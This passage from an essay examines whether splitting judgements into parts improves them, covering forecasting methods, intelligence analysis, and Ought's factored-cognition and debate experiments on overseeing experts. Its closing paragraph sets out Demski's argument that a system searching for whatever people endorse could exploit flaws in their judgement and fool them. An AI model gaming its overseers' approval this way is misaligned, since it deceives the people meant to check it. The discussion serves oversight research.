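Silver later conceded that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider reported. But Trump's nomination alone can't show that 2% was a bad forecast in August, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Arbital's page acknowledges this and mainly criticizes the 50% chance Silver gave to stages that Trump would reach only after a run of successes.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, as the mathematics requires. He saw no serious alternative route to revival, and said he wasn't a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had passed a threshold he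 set beforehand. He admitted that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they added up to a 75% chance of failing, which is the inflation support theory predicts when people list many ways of failing.

Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that it makes people think about each step and helps them avoid underestimating how long or difficult a project will be. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of website visitors will buy something, and he says it does much better there than guessing the overall rate. This is a fair example of multiplying stages successfully, but a business can count how many visitors reach each stage. Kaufman had no such counts for cryonics, and the manager has none for Harding.

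Yudkowsky concludes that people should give up this style of reasoning. His examples don't support going that far, since he has only two and he and its author disagree about one of them. But *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* notes that nobody has much direct evidence that multiplying stages improves forecasts either. It is more defensible to check the product against a direct estimate and reconsider both if they differ a lot.

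### Splitting on a related event

A person can also split a probability by using a related event, without listing the ways the outcome could happen or the steps leading to it. In this method, called conditioned assessment, she judges how likely the outcome is if the related event happens and if it doesn't, then averages the two estimates, weighted by how likely the related event is.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the economy will grow next year. She gives Harding a 60% chance of winning a client if it does and 30% if it doesn't. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. Because this is a weighted average, it has to fall between 30% and 60%. Dividing the year into more kinds of economy wouldn't push the answer towards zero the way multiplying more and more stages does.

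Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, tested this in two experiments. Graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and by conditioning on a related event. They answered the questionnaire more than once so that the researchers could check how stable their answers were. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic rule, in which the penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth. Giving a statement 90% incurs a penalty of 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

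Conditioned assessments were more stable and more accurate. Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which partly cancels random errors in the separate judgements and makes the answers less extreme.

Less extreme answers help only people who are overconfident, as people often are about general knowledge. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making them more extreme removed much of this bias. Conditioned assessment might have made those forecasts worse, though cancelling random errors would still have helped. Almanac questions also differ from forecasts because their answers are already settled, and a student who conditions on a half-remembered fact is in a better position than someone trying to think of an event relevant to a forecast about next year.

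### Scoring the parts of a rating

The manager's score sheet splits an overall rating of a person into parts. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic defence of such sheets in a 1979 article on improper linear models, his term for weighted sums with weights that nobody has worked out properly and that may even all be equal.

One of Dawes's examples used data on psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. Judges saw ten facts about each student and predicted the student's grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while adding up the ten facts with equal weights gave 0.60. He thought that people, and experts especially, are good at choosing which facts to consider and judging whether each should raise or lower the prediction, but bad at combining them.

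Equal weights work well partly because good qualities often go together. If one candidate is better than another on nearly everything, almost any weights will put her first. Harding and Webb are a bad case for equal weights, because Webb is better on four criteria and Harding is much better on the fifth, ease with clients. The choice depends almost entirely on how much that criterion should count, and Dawes's results don't help the manager decide that.

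She may also settle it without noticing. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when they saw it divided into more detailed attributes. The same thing happened to the branches of the car tree. If the manager's colleague had printed "ease with clients on the phone" and "ease with clients in person" as separate rows, and Harding had scored 5 and Webb 2 on both, Harding would have won, as he does if she deliberately counts ease with clients twice.

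In 2010, Hal Arkes and colleagues compared overall ratings with criterion-by-criterion ratings in three studies, two about colleges and one about job applicants. In the college studies, the combined criterion ratings followed the information about each college more closely than the overall ratings did. The combined ratings also agreed better with people's choices between pairs of colleges when there were ten colleges to rate, but not when there were 60. These results measure consistency, so they don't show that anyone picked a better college.

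In all three studies, people said they preferred the holistic method even though it had done worse, much like the participants who preferred a random interview to none. A researcher who asked people in the three studies which reasoning they endorsed would therefore have recorded holistic ratings.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony (2019) proposed the mediating assessments protocol, which is meant to preserve a role for overall judgement in large one-off decisions such as buying a company. The decision makers first agree on a short list of things to assess. They then use facts to assess each one as independently of the others as they can. They discuss the decision as a whole only after finishing all the assessments, and may then use their intuition.

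Kahneman had tried something similar as a young psychologist in the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers had been forming a general impression of how well each recruit would do, and these impressions predicted almost nothing. He had the interviewers score six traits one at a time, using factual questions about each. When they complained that he was turning them into robots, he asked them to add a step after scoring all six traits: close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall rating. The sum of the six scores predicted later performance much better than the old impressions had. To his surprise, the closed-eyes rating did just as well.

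This suggests that holistic judgements may go wrong because people make them too early. The manager already wanted Harding when she started on her sheet. Under the protocol, she would choose the criteria before meeting anyone and score both candidates on each one before deciding whom she wanted. But the army story doesn't isolate the effect of order, because Kahneman changed the questions too. Evidence from interviews is also only loosely relevant to buying a company, which nobody does often enough to see which method works.

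### A method that intelligence services endorse

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a useful test of whether professionals can recognise a good method. Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, designed it to stop intelligence analysts from settling too early on one explanation. In his account, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he calls it "a surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues, partly because it leaves a record of how the analyst reached her judgement. A US law passed in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq, required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind. American and British handbooks recommend ACH by name.

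An analyst using ACH makes a table with hypotheses as columns and pieces of evidence as rows. She rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), and removes evidence that doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. Then she adds up only the negative scores for each hypothesis and ranks the one with the least evidence against it first.

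Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example of the odd results ACH can produce. If five pieces of evidence score 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 for one hypothesis, and 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1 for another, ACH ranks the second higher because it doesn't count the four pieces of strong evidence for the first. The method also doesn't require analysts to consider how common each possibility was to begin with.

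Mandel and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to two groups. One group had just been trained in ACH and had to use it, while the other could work however they liked. The analysts read about a captured man from an imaginary region with four tribes, two friendly and two hostile. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. They then judged the probability that the man belonged to each tribe and, separately, the probabilities that he was friendly and that he was hostile. The researchers compared the tribe judgements with probabilities calculated using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, assuming that the 12 characteristics were independent within each tribe.

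| Measure | No set method | ACH | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the four tribe probabilities | 1.54 | 1.77 | 1 |
| Total for friendly and hostile | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Average error per tribe | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Correlation between rated and actual usefulness of the evidence | 0.17 | 0.68 | 1 |

Both groups' judgments fit support theory well. Their probabilities added up to about 1 for two possibilities and far more than 1 for four. The ACH group did slightly worse on the total for four possibilities and on average error, but with 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance.

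ACH clearly helped analysts see which evidence was useful, but it didn't lead to better answers. In the group with no set method, people who judged usefulness well also tended to be more accurate, but the ACH group showed almost no such relationship. It seems that the ACH analysts worked out which evidence mattered and then applied a scoring rule that made poor use of it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, studied how the same analysts used information and found that those using ACH were less likely to take the size of each tribe into account.

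Both groups would have done better by ignoring all the evidence and saying 25% for every tribe, which would have given an average error of about 0.14. Just repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have given an error of about 0.1.

A defender of ACH could say that real intelligence work rarely comes with exact percentages, and that Heuer meant the method to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Paul Lehner and colleagues found in 2008 that ACH reduced this bias in non-analysts but not in analysts, and Martha Whitesmith found no reduction in 2019. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ACH-style table did not reduce it either, and that most of the Dutch military analysts tested didn't show the bias in the first place. Analysts may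 have less of it because Heuer's warnings have been part of their training for decades. If so, his ideas could have helped them even if his table doesn't.

Six experiments on ACH, including the one with the four tribes, showed little or no sign of an overall benefit. The evidence is thin, since only three included working analysts, and two of those had just 12 and 7 analysts. But the agencies had adopted the method, taught it and written it into handbooks before they had even this much evidence. Heuer's reasons for it sound sensible, and an analyst who read them carefully could sincerely endorse a procedure that doesn't improve her accuracy.

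Mandel and colleagues had more success when they corrected the analysts' answers themselves. When someone's four probabilities added up to more than 1, they subtracted the same amount from each, so that 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 became 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25. (If this would have made a probability negative, they used the nearest valid set instead.) This cut the average error across all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15 and removed nearly all of the difference between the two groups. Averaging everybody's corrected figures reduced the error to 0.09. However, averaging also reduced the errors of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because random answers average out to about 25% for each tribe, which was already a better guess than most of the analysts had made. Unlike averaging random answers, averaging more analysts' answers also brought the order of the four tribes closer to the correct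 one.

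## Reasoning divided among people who each see one step

Ought wanted to find out whether people could solve hard problems by combining short contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". It split each problem among different people and kept the overall question from most of them. A manager who fills in a score sheet also answers one question in parts, but she has read both files and knows what the job involves.

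### The workspace

Ought called its basic unit a workspace. Each workspace holds one question, and one person works on it for perhaps 15 minutes. She can write notes on a scratchpad, ask sub-questions or reply. Each sub-question opens a new workspace for somebody else, who can ask further sub-questions, so the workspaces form a tree. A budget limits the tree's size, and anyone who asks a sub-question has to give it part of her own budget.

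The hiring decision might go through the system like this:

1. Someone sees the question "Should we hire Harding or Webb?" and a link to the two files, which she has no time to read.
2. She asks what the job mostly consists of, whose references are better and who is easier for clients to talk to.
3. Three other people each get one of these questions. The person with the references reads six letters, without knowing what the job is, and replies "Webb, slightly".
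4. The person with the question about clients has a long set of interview notes, so he asks someone else to list every remark in them about how the candidates dealt with people.
5. The answers come back to the first workspace as "mostly dealing with clients", "Webb, slightly" and "Harding, by a lot". The person there replies "Harding".

The links, which Stuhlmüller called pointers, let people ask about things too long to type. Without them, someone asking why a character in a novel crashed his car would have to paste in the novel.

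People in different workspaces share only questions, answers and links. If one person worked on the hiring decision for a month, she would form impressions that affected her answer but never appeared in her notes. Stuhlmüller wanted to rule out such hidden state, because software that imitates people can learn only from what they write down. A person can form few such impressions in 15 minutes, and whoever takes the next workspace starts with only the text.

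Isolation might also improve some judgements. The manager's liking for Harding could influence all five of her scores, whereas a stranger reading six letters has no favourite. For the same reason, Kahneman and colleagues wanted people to assess each part of a decision separately. Separate assessment also makes errors in the parts less likely to go in the same direction.

But isolation removes much of what people rely on in everyday thinking. The person reading the letters doesn't know that the job is mostly about clients, so she may leave out a remark about how patient Harding is on the telephone. People also lose what they would have learned along the way. A student halfway through a mathematics textbook has solved dozens of easier problems that taught her how to approach the next one. Someone who opens the book at that page with 15 minutes to spend can't catch up, and Stuhlmüller admitted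 that he didn't entirely know how to replace this gradual learning with explicit steps. People also have to write down judgements that are hard to put into words. The manager might have a good sense of how Harding would handle an angry client, but the person in the next workspace would get only a sentence about it.

### Reading questions and a programming relay

Ought (2018) reported on seven one-hour trials, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most of them, participants worked together on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when the group divided it, roughly 12 times as long. The groups therefore finished only a few of the questions they attempted, though Ought thought they could have solved many of the others with more time.

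*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes a looser arrangement that Ought also tried. A programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems, and then left her notes and code to someone who had not seen the puzzle. One puzzle was to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Players could read the original puzzle and everything their predecessors had written, and lacked only their predecessors' memory, so they were much less isolated than people in a tree of workspaces.

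Between September and November 2018, 103 programmers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in about 48 hours of total work. Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 41 players in the longest chain made substantial progress but never corrected one wrong line of code, probably because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the mistake.

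One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending his whole turn reading it. He did best when someone had left him a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Ought found that players needed several attempts to learn to spend less effort on solving the puzzle and more on making things easier for the next person. Programmers working alone have much less reason to do this, so the notes are a poor guide to how they normally solve puzzles.

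A good explanation doesn't always help the next person, either. Goldhaber and Evans mention an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When they also passed on their theories of why the tool worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because he stopped experimenting too soon.

The relay doesn't show that such problems are impossible to divide. Most players were new to the format, only 25 of the puzzles got a reasonable number of turns, and some players couldn't have solved their puzzle alone either. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it hadn't been particularly informative about the larger question, because he couldn't tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software had caused the poor results.

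### Checking an argument one step at a time

By late 2019, Ought had switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them check experts' answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version in which a judge with limited information must tell an honest expert from a malicious one. Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably, and had learned that participants didn't discover good strategies by themselves.

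Ought published its most detailed results in January 2020, in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. The experiment worked as follows:

1. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about it. She could choose a true claim or a false one, but she had to be at least 90% sure which it was. One claim was that the film "takes a progressive stance on gender relations".
2. Whether the claim was true or false, she built a case for it, with several subclaims and short quotations from the review to support each one.
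3. A second expert picked quotations that counted against each step.
4. Judges who hadn't seen the review looked at one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims, which they had to assume were true.
5. The researchers combined the estimates for each step, using at least four judges per step. They accepted the main claim only if its weakest step passed.

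The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 of these argument trees, 24 of which had true main claims. Some judgements came from people who saw only the claim, or the claim with quotations but no subclaims. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted.

| What the judges had to go on | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
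|---|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| One level of evidence: quotations | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Two levels of evidence: subclaims and quotations | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

With two levels of evidence, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, and rejected 14 other true claims. Ought valued precision over recall because it cared most about not accepting false claims.

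The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. The best result in the table is 34 right out of 49, but calling every claim false without reading anything would have gotten 25 right. Adding the second level of evidence to the first led the method to accept only one more true claim and one fewer false one.

The researchers also chose the scoring settings after they saw the data. With two levels, the best setting took something close to the lowest estimate for each step and required it to be above 23%, so a single doubtful judge could get an argument rejected. Other settings gave accuracies from 0.55 to 0.67. The settings mattered this much because judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle for this reason.

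The experiment had other problems. Ought's own employees wrote the claims, and they had instructions to choose ones that suited a two-level tree. Some judges saw several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded people who said it had affected them. No group of judges read the whole review, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy people lost by seeing only one step.

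The weakest-step rule would reject sound arguments more often as they got longer. Suppose judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, and these errors are independent. An argument with four steps, about the average here, would then fail 34% of the time even if every step was sound (1 − 0.9⁴). Ought hoped to eventually use trees with five levels. If each claim above the bottom level had three subclaims, such a tree would have 121 steps, and even a 1% error rate would cause about 70% of sound arguments to fail. The rule does make false claims easier to catch, because the judges need to find only one bad step.

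### Good judgement on too little evidence

One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". A judge saw two supporting quotations, one describing the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other describing the film as one about "slumming brats". Both descriptions could well fit high-school students, so a sensible judge might think the claim at least 60% likely to be true.

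The reviewer was being rude about immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, because it mentions, for example, that one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered through the text, and the second expert could quote only 200 characters when objecting. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that looks more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the rest of the review as well.

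A judge who accepted this claim may have reasoned well. She could look back at her step, approve of how she had weighed the two quotations, and still be wrong about the film. More careful thought wouldn't have helped, because she didn't have the information she needed.

The method could reject true claims for a similar reason. One review spends a paragraph on the small humiliations that a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps, including a stranger in a bar spoiling the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it is much evidence of the film's quality. At one typical setting, the method rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributed six of these rejections to evidence that was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree.

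Ought suggested letting the second expert write objections in her own words. The objection "One of the activists has finished college" is far shorter than 200 characters and would probably have settled the matter. But the judge would have to trust her or ask someone else to check, and a dishonest expert could also write a short, convincing objection.

### Written arguments for both answers

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether written arguments help people answer questions about a text they don't have time to read. They hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one, in at most 500 characters each, and both picked out supporting passages. Writers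 earned a bonus whenever a reader chose their answer, and five times as much if that answer was wrong.

The 194 readers had 90 seconds with a story before choosing between two answers. Some had only the story, some also had the selected passages, and some had both the passages and the arguments. For about half of the questions, the wrong answer had tempted both people who had read the story in a hurry and people who had read it properly. On these questions, readers were right 68.0% of the time with only the story, 73.3% with the passages, and 71.7% with the passages and the arguments. The passages seem to have helped, but adding the arguments did not.

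Readers were slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer, and nearly a quarter of those who answered a later survey said they had come to ignore the arguments. Parrish and colleagues note that neither writer could respond to the other. A false argument may be much less convincing once someone has pointed out its weak point.

Later experiments give some support to this idea. In another 2022 study, mostly the same team let the two sides rebut each other once, which didn't help readers either. But in 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate such questions over several rounds, in front of judges who could see only what the debaters quoted from the story. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. These judges followed the whole exchange, however, so the result doesn't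 show that people who each see one step would do as well.

Ought did not take its own experiments much further. Evans (2020) posted a link to the film-review results on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only comment came from Wei Dai, who thought the results inconclusive and asked whether this was the last update, since the further experiments Ought had talked about never seemed to appear. Ought turned to forecasting and then to Elicit. By September 2022, it was publishing tools for dividing a task among many calls to a language model, and its list of the project's results includes no later experiment with people. Ought has said that it may resume its activities if Elicit makes a profit for its investors.

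### The steps nobody can see

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, raised a more basic objection. He argued that the brain hides most of the steps in any thought, even one that seems completely explicit. On his account, people attribute a result to intuition when they can't explain afterwards how they reached it, but the process is just as hidden when they can.

Harth illustrated this by multiplying 12 by 17 and writing down what came to mind, which was 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then 170 + 34. Each answer simply appeared, as Ericsson and Simon would expect of results recalled from memory. So did the idea of splitting 12 into 10 and 2. Breaking up a problem therefore still relies on intuition. It replaces one large intuition with several small ones and adds the intuitions that suggest where to break the problem.

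Ought's approach can survive this problem, because small intuitions are easier to inspect than large ones. Anyone can check that 2 × 17 is 34 without knowing how Harth thought of it. The approach has trouble with intuitions that nobody can break into smaller ones. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is said to have solved a hard problem by seeing at once that the answer had to be a continued fraction, and then asking himself which one. Experts acquire abilities like this over thousands of hours, and a person with 15 minutes can't gain them by asking a sub-question.

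Harth's other worry was about choosing what to ask. People who work on a problem for a long time keep switching between questions and answers, and each answer helps them ask a better question. In his simple model, every answer adds a fixed proportion *c* to the progress a person has already made, so that after *t* questions

progress = (1 + c)^t

Suppose someone in a workspace has time for 50 questions. Other people do the work of answering them, so each answer increases her understanding by 10%, and she finishes with about 117 times what she started with. Someone working alone spends only a few seconds on each question and gains only 0.01% from it. But he can continue for years, and he overtakes her after about 48,000 questions.

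The numbers are invented, and Harth accepted that real progress is much less smooth. Another suggestion was that the person in the workspace could ask others what to ask next. Harth replied that finding the best questions is probably about as hard as solving the problem, because they depend on what earlier answers revealed. Explaining those answers to a newcomer also takes time, as the relay players discovered.

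He put the chance at 85% that Ought would fail to show people solving the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook when each person works for at most 30 minutes. Ought has published no such demonstration, but this is weak evidence that he was right because Ought moved on to other work.

Harth was more hopeful about dividing the work of checking an argument. Someone who knows only school algebra can verify one line of an advanced proof without understanding the theorem, because she can be shown everything the line depends on. Providing that context was much harder with the film reviews, where the meaning of "kids" depended on the rest of the page.

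### Five lights in a row

Harth's examples come mostly from introspection. In *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, Prystawski and Goodman (2025) looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning in people's errors, without asking anyone to describe their thoughts.

Participants saw a machine with five coloured lights connected in a row. Each neighbouring pair either always matched or never matched, and participants practised predicting one neighbour from the other until they rarely made mistakes. They then had to predict any light from any other, including pairs they had never seen together. Half of the 162 people in the analysis had five seconds per question, and the rest had no time limit. Each light was equally likely to be on or off, so no shortcut could beat guessing.

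People under time pressure did worse than the others at every distance between lights. Without the time limit, the odds of a correct answer were about eight times higher for neighbouring lights and about four times higher for distant ones. Prystawski and Goodman had expected people under time pressure to do nearly as well as the others on neighbouring lights but to fall to chance on distant ones, as if they had stopped reasoning.

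This looks more like people working along the row in both cases but making more mistakes at each step when they hurried. If someone has a chance *p* of getting any one step wrong, she reaches the right answer over *n* steps whenever she makes an even number of mistakes, because a second mistake reverses the first. The chance of this is

P(correct) = ½ × [1 + (1 − 2p)^n]

The table shows what the formula predicts for two invented error rates.

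| Steps between the lights | 5% error per step | 20% error per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | 91% | 68% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 4 | 83% | 56% |

The evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. People in a hurry were already closer to 50% on neighbouring lights, so they had less room to get worse on distant ones. Prystawski and Goodman note that people might instead have reasoned carefully and guessed when time ran out. Participants without a time limit took longer over distant lights than neighbouring ones, but not reliably longer over three or four steps than over two. This doesn't fit well with the idea that they took the steps one at a time.

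Even if the account is right, it is compatible with Harth's, because people may go from light to light without knowing how they produce each prediction. The task also made the steps unusually obvious. Participants had practised each connection separately and could see the row of lights throughout, whereas a manager choosing between Harding and Webb has no such row to follow.

The finding also matters for how much time people need in each workspace. If people under pressure go through the same steps less accurately, a tight time limit adds errors to each piece as well as leaving less thinking to record, and these errors can build up when others rely on the answers. In Ought's early trials, most participants had 90 seconds per workspace, and Ought came to suspect that the resulting "frantic action" was making the problems harder than necessary. It was more optimistic about letting people take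 their time but limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters.

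## The argument for aiming at endorsed reasoning, premise by premise

Ought put up with slow and awkward workspaces because it thought people could trust a system more if they could approve of how it reasoned. Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk does not set this out as a formal argument, but it can be reconstructed in four premises:

1. Methods that make thinking explicit change it.
2. The records they produce therefore don't capture everyday reasoning.
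3. This is no loss if people would endorse the changed reasoning.
4. A process built from endorsed steps deserves more trust than one that people judge only by its results.

If all four premises are true, someone who records human reasoning should aim for reasoning that people endorse. On the first premise, Ought claimed that its strategies "will necessarily change how people think". "Necessarily" is too strong for simple thinking aloud, which had no overall effect on performance in the 94 pooled studies, but it is fair for splitting a question among strangers. The second premise can be true even where the first is false, because a report that doesn't change someone's thinking can still leave most of it out.

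### Experts who can't explain themselves

The third premise is harder to defend when someone is reliably right but can't say why. The reasoning she can write down may be less accurate than the reasoning she uses, even if she endorses every word of it.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses couldn't say at first. Suppose the hospital had made one of them write down her reasons before raising an alarm. She might have relied on the signs of infection she knew from adults, but a few of the cues the nurses used were the opposite of the adult signs, so she could have endorsed a checklist that made her worse at spotting sick babies.

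The researchers eventually put the cues into words by asking about particular incidents, and the findings became the basis of a course for new nurses. But it took outside investigators to do this, and they went looking for the cues because the nurses were already known to be good.

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had mostly studied experts with impressive intuition. They expected to disagree, but mostly agreed that an intuition deserves trust if the situation contains reliable cues and the person has had enough chance to learn them. Feeling sure is a poor guide, because good and bad intuitions can feel the same. Nurses and fire commanders often meet both conditions. Stock traders generally don't, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have affected it.

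The nurse could therefore endorse a procedure instead of a list of steps, such as testing any baby that worries an experienced nurse. This seems sensible, and it partly rescues the third premise. But she would endorse it because such worries have usually proved right, so her endorsement would depend on results, which the fourth premise was supposed to make less important.

Klein's fire commanders show how a reasonable-sounding rule can hinder someone who follows it. Klein and his colleagues expected commanders to compare two options before acting. The commanders usually thought of only one, imagined carrying it out and changed it if they saw a problem. A commander sitting at a desk might well agree that a good decision requires at least two options, but following that rule at a fire could slow him down.

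The manager has much less to lose. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that listed personnel selection among the professions in which experience had not led to good performance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, stress that people need immediate, accurate feedback to become experts. If the manager hires Harding, she may wait a year to find out how good he is, and she will never find out how Webb would have done.

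For people in her position, an explicit version of their own judgement can be more accurate than the original. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and worked out statistically how each clinician weighted the scores. When he applied those weights to new cases, they almost always gave more accurate diagnoses than the clinician did. Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that the clinicians were inconsistent. The clinicians did not need to endorse the weights for this to work.

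The third premise is therefore safest where nobody has had a chance to develop skilled intuition. Ought mostly wanted help with questions of this sort, such as long-range forecasts and policy. Philip Tetlock found that experts were no better at long-term political forecasting than untrained people who read newspapers. But Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible. If they are right, endorsed reasoning won't do much better than a hunch.

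### The weird loop

Ought wanted software to take the steps people would endorse after deliberation, but the software was also meant to improve deliberation. Stuhlmüller called this a "weird loop" and saw an advantage in it, because people using the system might become better at judging it as it improved, much as a program that learns a game by playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. But Ought's loop differs from a game, where the rules determine who won, because the people whose thinking the system has changed also decide whether the change was an improvement.

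Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, and his predictions came true because he was infecting people.

Training people in a method of reasoning can similarly lead them to adopt standards that favor that method. If the manager's company makes her use score sheets for five years, she may come to believe that a good reason must fit into a row of a table. She will then see her first impressions as bad reasoning, whether or not they predict anything.

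Her approval could still be evidence that the sheets work. The strength of that evidence depends on how often people trained in a bad method come to reject it. Suppose a method is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90% of people trained in a good method endorse it.

| Share of trainees who would endorse a bad method | Chance that the method is good, once one trainee has endorsed it |
|---|---|
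| 80% | 53% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 5% | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but the history of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses suggests that the first row is realistic for some professions. Asking more trainees adds little if they all had the same teacher.

Trained people's judgments should carry some weight, because they may be the only ones who understand the method. Kahneman and Klein note that weaker chess players can see that a star's move is good when someone leads them through it, although they would never have found it. A discussion of *Meaning and Agency*, AI safety researcher Abram Demski's post on endorsement, includes the point that people could never improve if they could endorse only opinions identical to their own.

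An independent test has to rely on something other than the trainees' approval. The obvious test is to try the method on questions whose answers neither the trainees nor the designers know, without letting the method affect the answers. For example, the typhoid doctor could have tested his predictions by writing them down and leaving the patients alone.

Researchers could also train two similar groups in rival methods, show them how each method performed and let them switch. If most people leave one method and hardly anyone leaves the other, training alone can't explain their choices. Or researchers could ask a skilled user to argue for the opposite conclusion by the same method, much as Bell and colleagues proposed for Mr Johnson. If people endorse both arguments, their endorsement of either means little.

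Only the first test checks directly whether the answers are right, and it works only for questions that someone can eventually answer. For a forecast 50 years ahead, we would have to assume that a method that works over one year also works over 50.

### Good steps, bad whole

On the fourth premise, Stuhlmüller argued that any bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of steps that people had endorsed. He admitted that this was "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but thought it was a much better starting point than judging a system by its success at particular tasks.

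To see how it could go wrong, suppose 2,000 people apply to a company's training scheme, and half of them care for children or elderly relatives. Six employees each design one filter. One removes people with long employment gaps, another people who can't work evenings, a third people who live more than an hour away, and so on. Every filter keeps 90% of the remaining applicants without caring duties and 75% of the remaining carers. Each employee can give a decent reason for her filter and may well decide that the difference is tolerable.

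After six filters, 531 of the 1,000 applicants without caring duties remain (0.9⁶), but only 178 of the 1,000 carers (0.75⁶). Carers have fallen from half of the applicants to a quarter of those remaining, although nobody chose to exclude them.

Checking each filter more carefully wouldn't reveal this, because the problem comes from how the filters combine. A seventh employee could object to the final list, and any sensible version of Ought's method would include someone like her. But she would be judging the process partly by its result. She would also need to know which applicants were carers, and someone in an isolated workspace might see only 709 names. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment had the same difficulty when they needed evidence from elsewhere in the review.

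The fourth premise could still be true, because it is only a comparison. If the company judged its selection process only by how long recruits stayed, it might also fail to notice what had happened to the carers, and a critic would have no list of filters to examine. Recording the steps makes the cause of a bad result easier to find, even though it doesn't prevent the result.

### Searching for whatever people will endorse

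The six employees weren't trying to fool anyone. Demski argues in *Legitimate Deliberation* that a system that looked for steps people would approve of might end up fooling them.

Demski defines endorsement in terms of probability. Alice endorses Bob's judgement about a claim x if

P(x, for Alice, once she learns that Bob's probability is between a and b) is also between a and b

For example, suppose the manager learns that a recruiter puts Harding's chance of staying two years at between 70% and 80%. If her own estimate would then fall in that range, she endorses the recruiter's judgement on this question. Some theories of rationality require people to endorse their own future opinions in this sense. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, since people forget things and have opinions while drunk or exhausted.

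He objects to maximizing endorsement. A system could learn to predict what people endorse and then search for the option they would endorse most. He expects the system to find a flaw in how people decide what to endorse, and concludes that people shouldn't endorse the option that scores highest.

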